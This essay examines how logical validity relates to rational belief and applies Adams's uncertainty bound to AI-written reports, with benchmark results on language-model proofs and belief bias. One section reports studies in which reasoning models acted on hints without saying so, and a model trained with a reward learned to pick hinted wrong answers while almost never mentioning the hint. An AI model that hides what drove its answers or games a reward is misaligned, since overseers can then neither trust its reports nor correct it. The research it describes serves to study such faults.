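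The logician D. C. Makinson had made a similar point in 1965 with the preface paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, his example was a 1952 mathematics textbook whose author, Raymond Wilder, apologised in the preface for the errors in the text. Wilder believed each statement in the book but also believed that they were not all true. Both beliefs seem reasonable, and a 1982 reprint included three pages of corrections.

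In *Change in View*, Harman (2012) proposed a modest link between logic and reasoning. If a statement follows immediately from things someone believes, that can be a reason to believe it. He also suspected that logic had some further, special role in reasoning, but admitted that he couldn't say what it was.

### Three bridge principles

A bridge principle links facts about what follows from what to claims about what people ought to believe. In 2004 John MacFarlane classified possible bridge principles by three choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes. A principle can state what people ought to believe, may believe, or have a reason to believe. It can concern believing the conclusion or only not disbelieving it. The "ought", "may" or "reason" can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and conclusion separately, or to the whole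 combination of beliefs. These choices give 18 principles, three of which are in the table.

| Strength | If the premises entail the conclusion, then |
|---|---|
| Strong | anyone who believes the premises ought to believe the conclusion |
| Medium | people ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion |
| Weak | people have a reason not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion |

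To disbelieve a statement is to reject it as false, which is more than having no opinion about it.

The strong principle gives the wrong result in the kettle example. The clerk believes both premises, so the principle requires him to believe that the shop owes 4,500,000 yen. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that, because every statement entails itself, the principle also requires people to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they came to believe it. And it requires the impossible when the shortest proof of a conclusion has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Restricting the principle to conclusions that people know to follow would remove this last problem, but it wouldn't help the clerk, because if he has a certificate of validity, he knows that the conclusion follows.

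The medium principle gives the right result in the kettle case. The clerk rejects the conclusion, so he must give up at least one premise. The principle doesn't identify which one, but he can tell from what he knows about kettle prices. The principle also doesn't require people to clutter their minds with trivial conclusions, since they can comply by never considering them. The preface case is a problem for the principle, because Wilder believed each statement in his book but disbelieved their conjunction (the single long statement that joins them with "and"), which they entail. MacFarlane responded that an author in this position has conflicting obligations and will violate one of them whatever he does.

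The weak principle excuses Wilder, because modesty about his own reliability can outweigh his reason for consistency. But it is too lenient on the clerk. It implies only that he has some reason not to accept both premises while rejecting what they entail, which suggests that a stronger opposing reason could make this acceptable. A good principle would be strict about arguments with two premises and lenient about arguments with thousands. None of these three principles can do both, because they don't take the number of premises into account.

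### Other replies to Harman

Some logicians think Harman's idea of logic was too narrow. Non-monotonic logics describe how new information removes conclusions, and other systems describe belief revision directly. Harman answered that such systems either rely on an unexplained link between logic and belief or fail at their purpose.

Another reply is that people want true beliefs, and valid arguments never lead from truth to falsehood. Harman could agree and still ask what is special about logic. Someone who believes a bag is red shouldn't deny that it is coloured, although that inference isn't formally valid, and physics and chemistry also rule out some combinations of beliefs. This is a problem for philosophers who want to define logic by its authority over thought, but it matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on a certificate, because logic can be useful even if other subjects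 also constrain belief.

Niko Kolodny went further than Harman and argued that there is no requirement of consistency as such. On his view, if the clerk kept all his beliefs, his mistake would be holding one that the evidence doesn't support. Consistency is a by-product of following the evidence. If it were a goal in itself, the clerk could achieve it just as well by concluding, against the evidence, that kettles cost millions.

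Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that both sides have confused three kinds of assessment. A principle can guide people while they reason, set a standard for judging their beliefs from outside, or be a basis for praising and blaming them. "Believe all the consequences of your beliefs" is unworkable as guidance, but Harman's objections about limited memory and time don't show that it fails as a standard for judging beliefs.

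Other philosophers think the authority of logic comes from public discussion. People who assert something offer it for others to use, so they must defend what follows from it or take it back. This view suits AI systems best because it doesn't depend on whether a program has beliefs. For instance, a company that publishes an AI system's report must defend what follows from the report or correct it.

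### How uncertainty adds up

The three bridge principles treat belief as all or nothing, but few premises are certain. Let P(A) be the probability that A is true, and let u(A) = 1 − P(A) be its uncertainty, the probability that it is false. The American philosopher Ernest Adams made the following result famous, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits it originally to Patrick Suppes in 1966. If premises A₁, …, Aₙ entail C, then

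u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

The proof takes three steps:

1. The argument is valid, so whenever C is false, at least one premise is false.
2. Therefore the probability that C is false is no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
3. That probability is no greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the sum counts any case in which several premises are false more than once.

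In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) illustrates the result with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a box of length 1. They have to overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if one premise is 90 per cent probable and the other 80 per cent, there is at least a 70 per cent chance that both are true.

She also gives a pair of examples to show the difference validity makes. Suppose Mary is 90 per cent likely to get a higher mark than John, and John is 80 per cent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Then Mary is at least 70 per cent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Now suppose the three play tennis, and Mary is 90 per cent likely to beat John, and John is 80 per cent likely to beat Sue. Nothing follows about Mary's chances against Sue, which could even be zero, because tennis results don't have to form a ranking.

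A valid inference from a few very probable premises guarantees a very probable conclusion. If two premises are each 99 per cent probable, the conclusion is at least 98 per cent probable. But this guaranteed minimum falls with each new premise, as the table shows for premises that are all 99 per cent probable.

| Number of premises | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Probability that all are true, if they are independent |
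|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 0% | 13% |

The last column is the product of the premises' probabilities, so for 50 premises it is 0.99⁵⁰. This is the probability of the conclusion if the premises are independent and the conclusion is their conjunction. A weaker conclusion may well be more probable, because it can be true even when a premise is false. For example, if the order record is wrong, the shop might still owe Ms Ito a refund for some other reason.

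The middle column gives the best general guarantee available. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* shows that the conclusion can be this uncertain whenever the argument needs all its premises. Suppose an argument has 100 premises, and there are 100 equally likely situations, each with a different premise false and the rest true. Each premise is true in 99 of the 100 situations, but they are never all true together.

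Adams and Levine treat independence as an inductive assumption. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but all its credibility comes from this assumption. In the row for 100 premises, for example, logic alone guarantees nothing above 0 per cent, and assuming independence raises the figure to 37 per cent.

On the other hand, a million valid steps from three premises add no more uncertainty than a single step would. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests on three axioms, so it can run through well over a million definitions and lemmas without becoming less trustworthy at each one.

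### A bridge principle with numbers

Hartry Field turned Adams's result into the bridge principle that if the premises entail the conclusion, people's degrees of belief ought to respect the inequality. Field had argued that validity is better explained by how it constrains belief than by truth preservation, and this principle is the constraint he had in mind.

Suppose the clerk is 99 per cent sure of the refund rule and only 1 per cent sure that the shop owes Ms Ito 4,500,000 yen. The conclusion's uncertainty, 99 per cent, can't exceed the rule's 1 per cent plus the record's uncertainty. The record must therefore be at least 98 per cent uncertain, so the clerk can give it at most a 2 per cent chance of being right. He could also satisfy this limit by becoming confident that kettles cost millions of yen, and only his other evidence rules that out.

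Wilder does not have this problem. If his book contained 1,000 statements and he was 99.5 per cent sure of each, their uncertainties would add up to 5, and he could doubt as much as he liked that all of them were true. Field's principle therefore rightly allows less doubt about the conclusions of short arguments than about those of long ones.

Harman doubted that people could reason this way, because each new statement doubles the number of combinations of statements that might need a probability. Edgington concedes that exact degrees of belief are an idealisation, but people can often judge that one thing is much more likely than another. The main lesson of Adams's result holds even when the numbers are rough. A computer can store more probabilities than a person, but somebody still has to supply them.

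### The lottery and the conjunction of beliefs

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. A lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to believe anything that is at least 99 per cent probable. Then it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. If it is also rational to join rational beliefs with "and", then it is rational to believe that all the tickets will lose. But one of them is certain to win, so the result is a belief in a contradiction.

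Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, identifies three principles that cannot all be right:

- It is rational to believe a statement if and only if it is rational to be confident of it above some threshold short of certainty.
- If it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe their conjunction.
- It is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction.

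Hardly anyone gives up the ban on contradictions. Kyburg instead gave up the conjunction principle and allowed people to hold beliefs that cannot all be true, provided that no single belief is contradictory. Critics ask why philosophers would then bother to solve paradoxes, which are usually small sets of plausible statements that cannot all be true. One answer is that inconsistency is tolerable only when it arises from many beliefs taken together.

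Adams's arithmetic supports that answer. If a set of statements is inconsistent, at least one is always false, so their uncertainties add up to at least 1. Four inconsistent statements therefore can't all be more than 75 per cent probable, and anyone who is confident of all four has made a mistake. With 100 inconsistent statements, each can be 99 per cent probable, as in the lottery.

Most philosophers later found the consequences of giving up the conjunction principle unacceptable, and tried to replace the threshold instead. Dana Nelkin argues that a high statistical probability is never enough by itself to make a belief rational. She can rationally believe that she will be in Munich next month, because she has made plans and bought a plane ticket, but not that her lottery ticket will lose, because she has only the odds to go on. This holds even though a flight is more likely to be cancelled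 than a given ticket is to win a million-ticket lottery. Hannes Leitgeb requires the probability to stay high if the believer learns more. If the believer learned that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 8, the probability that ticket 7 will lose would fall to about a half, so a belief that it will lose can fail his test.

Nelkin's proposal does not help with the preface paradox, because Wilder based his statements on proofs and careful checking, not just statistics. If he may believe each statement, the conjunction principle still leads him to believe that the book has no errors. Douven reports that philosophers are far from agreeing about the lottery paradox.

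People who use AI reports can often avoid this dispute, because deciding what to do depends more on probabilities than on whether to call something a belief. Edgington gives the example of a disease whose only known treatment has no ill effects and works 40 per cent of the time. A patient shouldn't believe that it will cure her, but she has good reason to take it.

### Premises in a long AI report

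Some AI systems now search for sources and write long reports with citations. Suppose that such a report reaches its conclusion by valid steps from 50 premises, some retrieved from documents and others recalled from training. If each premise is 99 per cent probable and the conclusion depends on all of them, the reader is guaranteed only that the conclusion is at least 50 per cent probable. This limit would apply even if the written steps were exactly how the model reached its answer.

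In practice, premises in such reports are often less than 99 per cent reliable. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a system that writes reports for venture capital investors. Two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 reports, an average of 12 per report. They found that 84.2 per cent of the claims had full support, 93.3 per cent had at least partial support, and 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. If each premise had an 84.2 per cent probability of being true, the uncertainties of 12 premises would add up to 1.9. Because this sum exceeds 1, validity would guarantee no minimum probability above zero for a conclusion that needed all 12. If the premises were also independent, the chance that all 12 were true would be about 13 per cent.

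They also found nine important issues that the reports had left out. An omission can't make a valid argument invalid, but an investor who knew about a missing issue might have doubted a premise or asked a different question.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, requires separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports a claim and whether the claim is true, because either can hold without the other. Other sources may count towards the second verdict but not the first. Adams's result concerns truth, so a reader who has checked only the citations still has to estimate how reliable the sources are.

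Giving a model the right source doesn't ensure that it states the right premise. *DataSTORM* (2026) reports a check of 50 numerical claims that an AI system had drawn from databases. None of the queries was clearly wrong, but 10 per cent of the numbers in the system's reports didn't match the tables the queries returned. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 numbers without proper support. Of these, 47 did appear in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A reader who only searched the files for such a number would have found it and wrongly approved the premise.

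Models also exaggerate what papers contain. In a test in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six AI systems were given a set of papers and asked whether earlier work had already studied a research question. They made 38 claims that a paper was a near match for the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked their own claims, they withdrew 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Dropping the withdrawn claims would raise the share of correct ones from 32 to 64 per cent, which is still a poor basis for an argument with many premises.

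### Redundant and irrelevant premises

A conclusion that would still be true if a few premises were false is much safer than one that depends on every premise. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. The answers entail that exactly 629 of the people are Democrats, but nobody should be confident of that, since a single wrong answer could make it false. If each answer is 99 per cent reliable, the uncertainties of the 1,000 answers add up to 10, which is more than 1, so the validity of the inference doesn't guarantee the conclusion any minimum probability above zero.

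"At least 600 are Democrats" is much better supported, because it is false only if at least 30 of the 629 Democratic answers are wrong. Adams and Levine's refined bound gives each premise a weight of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest set of premises that includes it and whose removal would break the argument, counting only sets in which every premise is needed to break it. Here n is 30, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 629 × 0.01 ÷ 30, or 21 per cent. The conclusion is therefore at least 79 per cent probable whether or not the errors are independent, and practically certain if they are.

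Errors that occur together have opposite effects on the two kinds of conclusion. Suppose 100 premises come from one database that has a 99 per cent chance of being completely right and is otherwise completely wrong. A conclusion that needs all 100 is then at least 99 per cent probable, compared with 37 per cent if the premises were independent. But "at least 600 are Democrats" would no longer be nearly certain if errors came in batches of 30 or more, for example because one interviewer had filled in the forms without calling anybody. Agreement between many retrieved documents is similarly weak evidence if they were all copied from the same press release.

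The refined bound gives an irrelevant premise a weight of zero. If a report contains 200 factual claims but the proof of its conclusion uses only 8 of them, the other 192 cannot reduce the guarantee. If each of those 8 is 99 per cent probable, the conclusion is at least 92 per cent probable. A reader can use a formal proof to find out which premises the conclusion uses, and then check only those 8.

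### What a certificate of validity entitles a user to

A certificate of validity justifies its user in believing only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. In the kettle example, this means that if the shop owes every customer who returns an unopened item the price she paid, and Ms Ito returned an unopened kettle for which she paid 4,500,000 yen, then the shop owes her 4,500,000 yen. The clerk can be certain of this conditional claim, apart from any doubt about the checker and the translation, and still be almost certain that the shop does not owe Ms Ito that amount.

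The user has to supply probabilities for the premises to get from the conditional to a probability for the conclusion. Any doubt about the certificate has to be added to the doubts about the premises, because the conclusion can be false only if a premise is false or the argument isn't valid. In the test of Amazon's service at its strictest setting, about one approval in 18 (5.6 per cent) was wrong. If that rate applied to an approved argument with two premises at 99 per cent, its conclusion would be at least 92 per cent probable, and most of the remaining doubt would come from the certificate.

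A useful certificate would therefore list every premise the conclusion depends on and the source of each, such as a policy, a database, a web page or the model's memory. If it gave only the conclusion and the word "valid", a busy clerk could easily read it as an instruction to pay.

The conditional can also be used in reverse, to find mistakes in the premises. If the clerk finds the receipt and learns that the shop owes Ms Ito only 4,500 yen, he knows from the certificate that the rule or the order record contains a mistake, and he can correct it before the assistant uses it for the next customer.

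## Do language models reason validly?

The answer depends partly on what a test counts as following from the premises. Researchers have used two main standards, and the same score means different things under each.

### What tests have counted as "following"

In 2005, researchers launched a series of challenges in which a program read a short text and decided whether a second sentence followed from it. People supplied the answer key by judging what they would infer themselves. The linguist Christopher Manning defended this practice in 2006, arguing that the standard should be "what a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text". He wanted judges who were awake, careful and moderately well informed, but not experts in semantics. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote him and call the approach "entailment by democracy" in a survey of such tests in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs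 With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

Most readers of "Some students managed to pass the exam" would infer that some students did not pass. This doesn't follow logically, because the sentence is also true if everybody passed. A model that makes the inference may therefore be right by Manning's standard even though the inference is logically invalid. A score of 90 per cent under his standard means that the model agreed with the judges nine times out of ten. That is useful to know about a program that has to understand ordinary English, but a model could get part of the score by copying common human mistakes.

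Later collections, such as RuleTaker and ProofWriter, start from formulas and turn them into simple English sentences like "Big people are rough". Logic determines the right answer regardless of what readers think, so a wrong answer is a logical error. Most of these tests require only a verdict, though, so a model can still get the right answer by guessing. Only seven of the 33 reasoning tests that Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare use a program to check the model's reasoning.

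### Proofs that a program can check

One of the seven is their own test, ProofGrid. They tested 24 models on problems in which letters stand for sentences, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. In most tasks the models write or check proofs in a small formal language that the prompt explains in full, and a program grades the result. The newest models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

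The table gives results from four tasks. "Short proofs" usually involve about three simple sentences. In "harder proofs", models may take any step whose conclusion follows from the lines it cites. "Bare axioms" allows only three axiom patterns and one rule, modus ponens. In "faults found", the model must find the first error in a faulty proof.

| Model | Short proofs, strict marking | Short proofs, lenient marking | Harder proofs | Bare axioms | Faults found |
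|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% | 71% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% | 14% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 33% | 12% | 67% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 22% | 12% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Lenient marking ignores slips that don't damage the argument. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its proof perfectly in English, then read "p and q and r" as "(p and q) and r" when the language's rules required "p and (q and r)". Correcting such slips raised the average score on short proofs by 19 percentage points. Lenient marks better indicate whether a model can reason, but anyone who wants a certificate needs a proof that passes the strict checker.

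The harder problems vary a great deal. In one family, the premises require at least half of one group of sentences to be true and at most half of another, and these requirements conflict. No small set of premises reveals the conflict, so the solver has to find an unstated counting argument. No model solved 40 per cent of these. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified more than a dozen problems as disguised puzzles about colouring the points of a network, and reasoned about them in those terms.

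For the fault-finding task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou corrupted 53 of 300 correct proofs. A model that approved every proof would have been right 82 per cent of the time, so the table covers only the corrupted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro never approved a corrupted proof, though it sometimes identified the wrong line as the error. DeepSeek V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs.

Some models also treated their failure to find a proof as evidence that none existed. In a task with 200 incomplete proofs, 193 of which could be completed, DeepSeek V3 labeled 156 impossible to complete, with a typical confidence of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 once incorrectly reported a counterexample to a valid argument.

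These tests used older AI systems. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude shows that a current model can produce a very large amount of valid reasoning when a checker filters its output. But the finished archive omits the failed attempts, so it provides little evidence of how often the model's unchecked steps are valid. The closest evidence on newer models is Andrieu and Sileo's modal logic test, in which GPT-5.6 Luna still made many mistakes after reasoning.

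### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Many of the failed proofs in ProofGrid contained surprisingly simple mistakes. GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4, then A10", which is the same mistake as inferring that Ms Ito returned an unopened item because the shop owes her a refund.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested whether the models would accept these inferences when asked about them separately. For each of nine leading models, they took every harder proof that contained a step whose conclusion didn't follow from the lines it cited. They picked one such step from each proof and asked the same model whether the inference was valid.

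| Model | Proofs with a faulty step, out of 300 | Faulty steps the model rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 100% |
| o3 | 79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 100% |

The models also supplied correct counterexamples, so they weren't just rejecting everything. They rated the questions easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a five-point difficulty scale.

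Arkoudas and Batzoglou define an index of "epistemic stability". If r is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step it rejects elsewhere, the index is 1 − log(1 + 5r)/log 6, which runs from 1 for perfect consistency to 0. GPT-5.2 has the highest score, 0.62. They interpret this as a nearly 40 per cent chance that a given proof conflicts with the model's own judgement, but the logarithm exaggerates small shares. The actual share is 58 out of 300 proofs, or 19 per cent, which is still high for a mistake that is trivial for the model.

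One proposed cause of the errors is how language models work. An ordinary program can hand a small problem to a subroutine that receives only the information it needs, but when a language model writes line 42 of a proof, everything earlier in the text can influence the result. Nobody has shown that this explains the errors, but the finding suggests a simple safeguard, asking the model about each step in a fresh conversation. The experiment covered only faulty steps, so we don't know how many correct steps the models would also reject.

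Valid steps add no uncertainty to a conclusion, but that offers limited reassurance about a language model, because its steps are only probably valid until something checks them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conservatively estimate that GPT-5.2 made about 9 logical errors per 1,000 lines of proof and GPT-5 about 40. At either rate, a long argument could easily contain an error.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

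People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, and psychologists have documented this bias since the 1980s. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for it in ten open models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about categories. Two of their valid examples have the same form:

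- All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines.
- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats.

The models had to classify each argument as valid or invalid. The table shows Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy when it answered directly and when it reasoned first.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments, direct answer | 100.0% | 60.9% |
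| Invalid arguments, direct answer | 67.5% | 98.0% |
| Valid arguments, reasoning first | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Invalid arguments, reasoning first | 86.6% | 100.0% |

When the model answered directly, it was almost perfect if validity and truth matched, and much worse if they didn't. The gap, averaged over valid and invalid arguments, was 35 percentage points, but it fell to about 10 when the model reasoned before answering. For Qwen3-14B, the gap fell from 21 points to 1.

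The answer key assumes traditional logic. In Tarski's models, "all canines are cats" is true if there are no canines, so neither of the two conclusions follows without the added premise that there are labradors or canines. A language model that had learned modern logic could therefore have correct answers marked wrong. This is a fair objection to the absolute scores, but it can't easily explain the gap, because Bertolazzi and colleagues balanced the forms of argument across true and false conclusions.

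Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked inside the models, which represent a text at each layer as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over the arguments that a model classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid, which gave a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model classified as true or false. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated and −1 for opposite. In their two main models, the similarity between validity and plausibility averaged 0.53 to 0.64, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two control concepts. Models in which the validity and plausibility directions were closer also showed more bias.

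A correlation like this could be an accident, so they changed a model's internal state directly. Adding the plausibility direction made the model call invalid arguments valid, and adding the validity direction made it call false statements true. Their correction, which separated the two concepts, reduced the bias and improved accuracy. The models seem to use something like a general concept of "correct" for both judgments. That is a serious fault in a judge of validity, because a clerk can use an absurd conclusion to find a false premise only if the clerk knows that the argument is valid.

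SemEval-2026, a set of competitions in language processing, included a contest on separating content from form in syllogisms. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a strong content effect in the small model Qwen 3 4B. The team got better results when the model only translated each syllogism into a formula and a theorem prover judged its validity. Another entry, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reduced the bias without a prover by training small models on a mix of English and logical notation. The UFAL-CUNI team also criticised the contest's main ranking measure, which was so sensitive on a small sample that it could heavily penalise an accurate system with little bias.

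All these models are small by current standards. Those in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments have at most 32 billion parameters. The results show how the confusion can arise and how much reasoning helps, but not how much of the confusion remains in the leading models of late 2026.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A model can give the right verdict with a bad argument. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in 10,830 responses from ten models to 1,083 problems. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o translated the premises, the conclusion and each written step into first-order logic. A theorem prover then tested whether each step followed from the premises, contradicted them or did neither. Finally, it tested whether the correct steps were enough to prove the right answer.

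Asked to judge the statement "Fiona is not big", GPT-3.5 instead proved that Anne is big. It still gave the right answer, because the two statements happened to have the same truth value. In another problem, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 assumed that Sally was a "gorpus", which the premises didn't establish, and built a neat proof on that assumption. Conversely, GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is white but then gave the wrong verdict.

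Models trained to reason at length did better than general models with similar scores. On the simplest collection, more than 96 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's responses had only correct steps and a complete proof, while Llama 3.1 8B often reached the right answer without a complete proof. Marking only the answers would have missed most of this difference.

The prover could check only what GPT-4o had translated. Translation failed for 32 per cent of responses to FOLIO, a collection written in more natural English, and for about 1 per cent of responses to each of the other two collections. Zheng and colleagues also compared the prover's result for the conclusion with the known answer and, if the two differed, had GPT-4o try again, up to three attempts in all. This is reasonable for studying models on problems with known answers, but the method would be less reliable for new questions, where there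 is no known answer to compare with.

### Did the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought with no errors can still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Checking the steps doesn't show whether the account is accurate, and neither does asking the model whether it agrees with them. An earlier test, LogicNLI, checked whether models that gave the right answer also accepted the intermediate conclusions of a standard proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou object that accepting those conclusions is no evidence that a model used them to reach its answer.

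A better method is to change something that affects the answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude's reasoning acknowledged using the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the reasoning typically gave other grounds for the answer.

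In a further experiment, a model was trained on questions where it earned a reward for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose that answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of six such settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without artificial hints. They asked ordinary questions in pairs, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time. When a model consistently favours "yes" or "no" on a type of question, that preference probably explains its answers better than its arguments do. They found this pattern in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with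 extended thinking.

The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. The paired questions detect only hidden influences that produce contradictory answers, whereas the hint experiment supplies an influence and selects the cases where it worked. So neither the 25 per cent nor the 0.04 per cent is an estimate of how often the model's everyday reasoning is honest. Both studies used 2025 models, and neither figure should be applied to their successors.

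The written reasoning can also improve a model's answers. It removed most of the bias in the syllogism experiment and greatly improved DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on Andrieu and Sileo's test. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to solve a problem that it can't solve in one go. Even then, some of those steps may have no effect on the answer.

### When the process behind an argument matters

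Whether the steps are faithful matters little if somebody can check the argument on its own. If the premises are true and the argument is valid, the shop owes Ms Ito her refund, even if the assistant approved it only because it approves nearly every refund. Similarly, a proof that passes a kernel is just as good if it was found by luck.

This also makes it legitimate to repair an argument after the fact. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi et al., 2026) describes a system that translates a chain of thought into a structured form, reports faulty steps to the model, and has it revise them. One language model first extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the chain, because otherwise it might leave out a constraint that the reasoning violated. A program then checks the arithmetic, any constraints it can evaluate, and whether each step relies only on earlier ones. The revised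 chain may be an even less accurate account of what produced the first answer, but it can be a better argument.

The program cannot check every step, though. For the others, such as those that depend on common sense, the user again relies on a language model's judgement. If that model tends to approve whatever sounds plausible, laying the reasoning out in clear steps won't correct that tendency.

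The process matters most when the stated premises don't guarantee the conclusion. A sound argument's conclusion is true whatever facts the argument leaves out, since adding them would not make it invalid. But an omitted fact could undermine the influenza diagnosis. If the assistant had seen a negative influenza test and left it out, its statements about the fever, the cough and the season would all still be true. A doctor who checked every line would find nothing wrong, so they would also need to know what else the assistant had seen and whether it had taken it into account.

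## Why do useful inferences fail the definition, and can added premises repair them?

Even if the assistant has left nothing out, its influenza diagnosis is still invalid. So is this argument:

- The patient was born on a Tuesday.
- So the patient has influenza.

Both arguments have counterexamples, and the definition of validity doesn't depend on how many there are or how probable they are. It therefore rejects a doctor's diagnosis of influenza based on knowing that nine in ten patients with these symptoms had it, as well as the same diagnosis based only on the patient's date of birth. A specification should accept inferences that people should rely on, such as the doctor's, and reject those they shouldn't.

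To tell the two apart, we would need a reason to think that what has held for earlier patients will hold for this one. David Hume argued that no argument can give us one.

### Hume's argument

Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, uses the example of bread. All the bread of a certain appearance that I have eaten has nourished me, so I expect the next piece to nourish me too. Hume's challenge to this inference goes as follows:

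1. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, divides the objects of reasoning into relations of ideas and matters of fact. That three times five is half of thirty is a relation of ideas, which people can discover by thought alone. That the next piece of bread will nourish me is a matter of fact.
2. I can describe a piece of bread that looks the same and does not nourish me, without contradicting myself. So thought alone cannot take me from the past bread to the next piece.
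3. The inference must therefore rely on a further principle, that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
4. Thought alone cannot establish this principle either, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change.
5. Experience cannot establish it. "Nature has been uniform so far, so it will go on being uniform" is an inference from observed to unobserved cases, so it relies on the principle it is supposed to support.
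6. So neither kind of argument supports the inference.

According to *The Problem of Induction*, Hume accepted that people draw such inferences and asked what they are based on. Weakening the conclusion to "the next piece will probably nourish me" doesn't help, because there is also no contradiction in supposing that inductions usually go wrong.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss a similar argument about programs that learn from data. Suppose that each morning for three days, a program predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Whatever rule the program follows, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one of them. So every program, even one that always predicts a change from the day before, gets all three days right in one history,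 two right in three, one right in three and none right in one.

David Wolpert, who proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because the average treats every history as equally probable. Each day is then like a fair coin toss, so earlier days carry no information about later ones, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. But they accept the weaker result that for any algorithm that uses only data, there are situations in which it does badly and another does well. Every such algorithm needs a bias towards some patterns over others, and the data cannot show that the bias is right.

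### Green and grue

Logicians can recognise many valid arguments by their form. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the most obvious form for induction, "all the Fs observed so far are G, so all Fs are G", doesn't reliably identify good inductions.

Choose a future date, such as 1 January 2030. An object is grue if someone observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that people have observed so far is green, and so every one is also grue. Now compare two inductions:

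- All the emeralds observed so far are green. So all emeralds are green.
- All the emeralds observed so far are grue. So all emeralds are grue.

Both premises are true and both arguments have the same form. But if somebody digs up an emerald in 2030, it will be green by the first argument and blue by the second.

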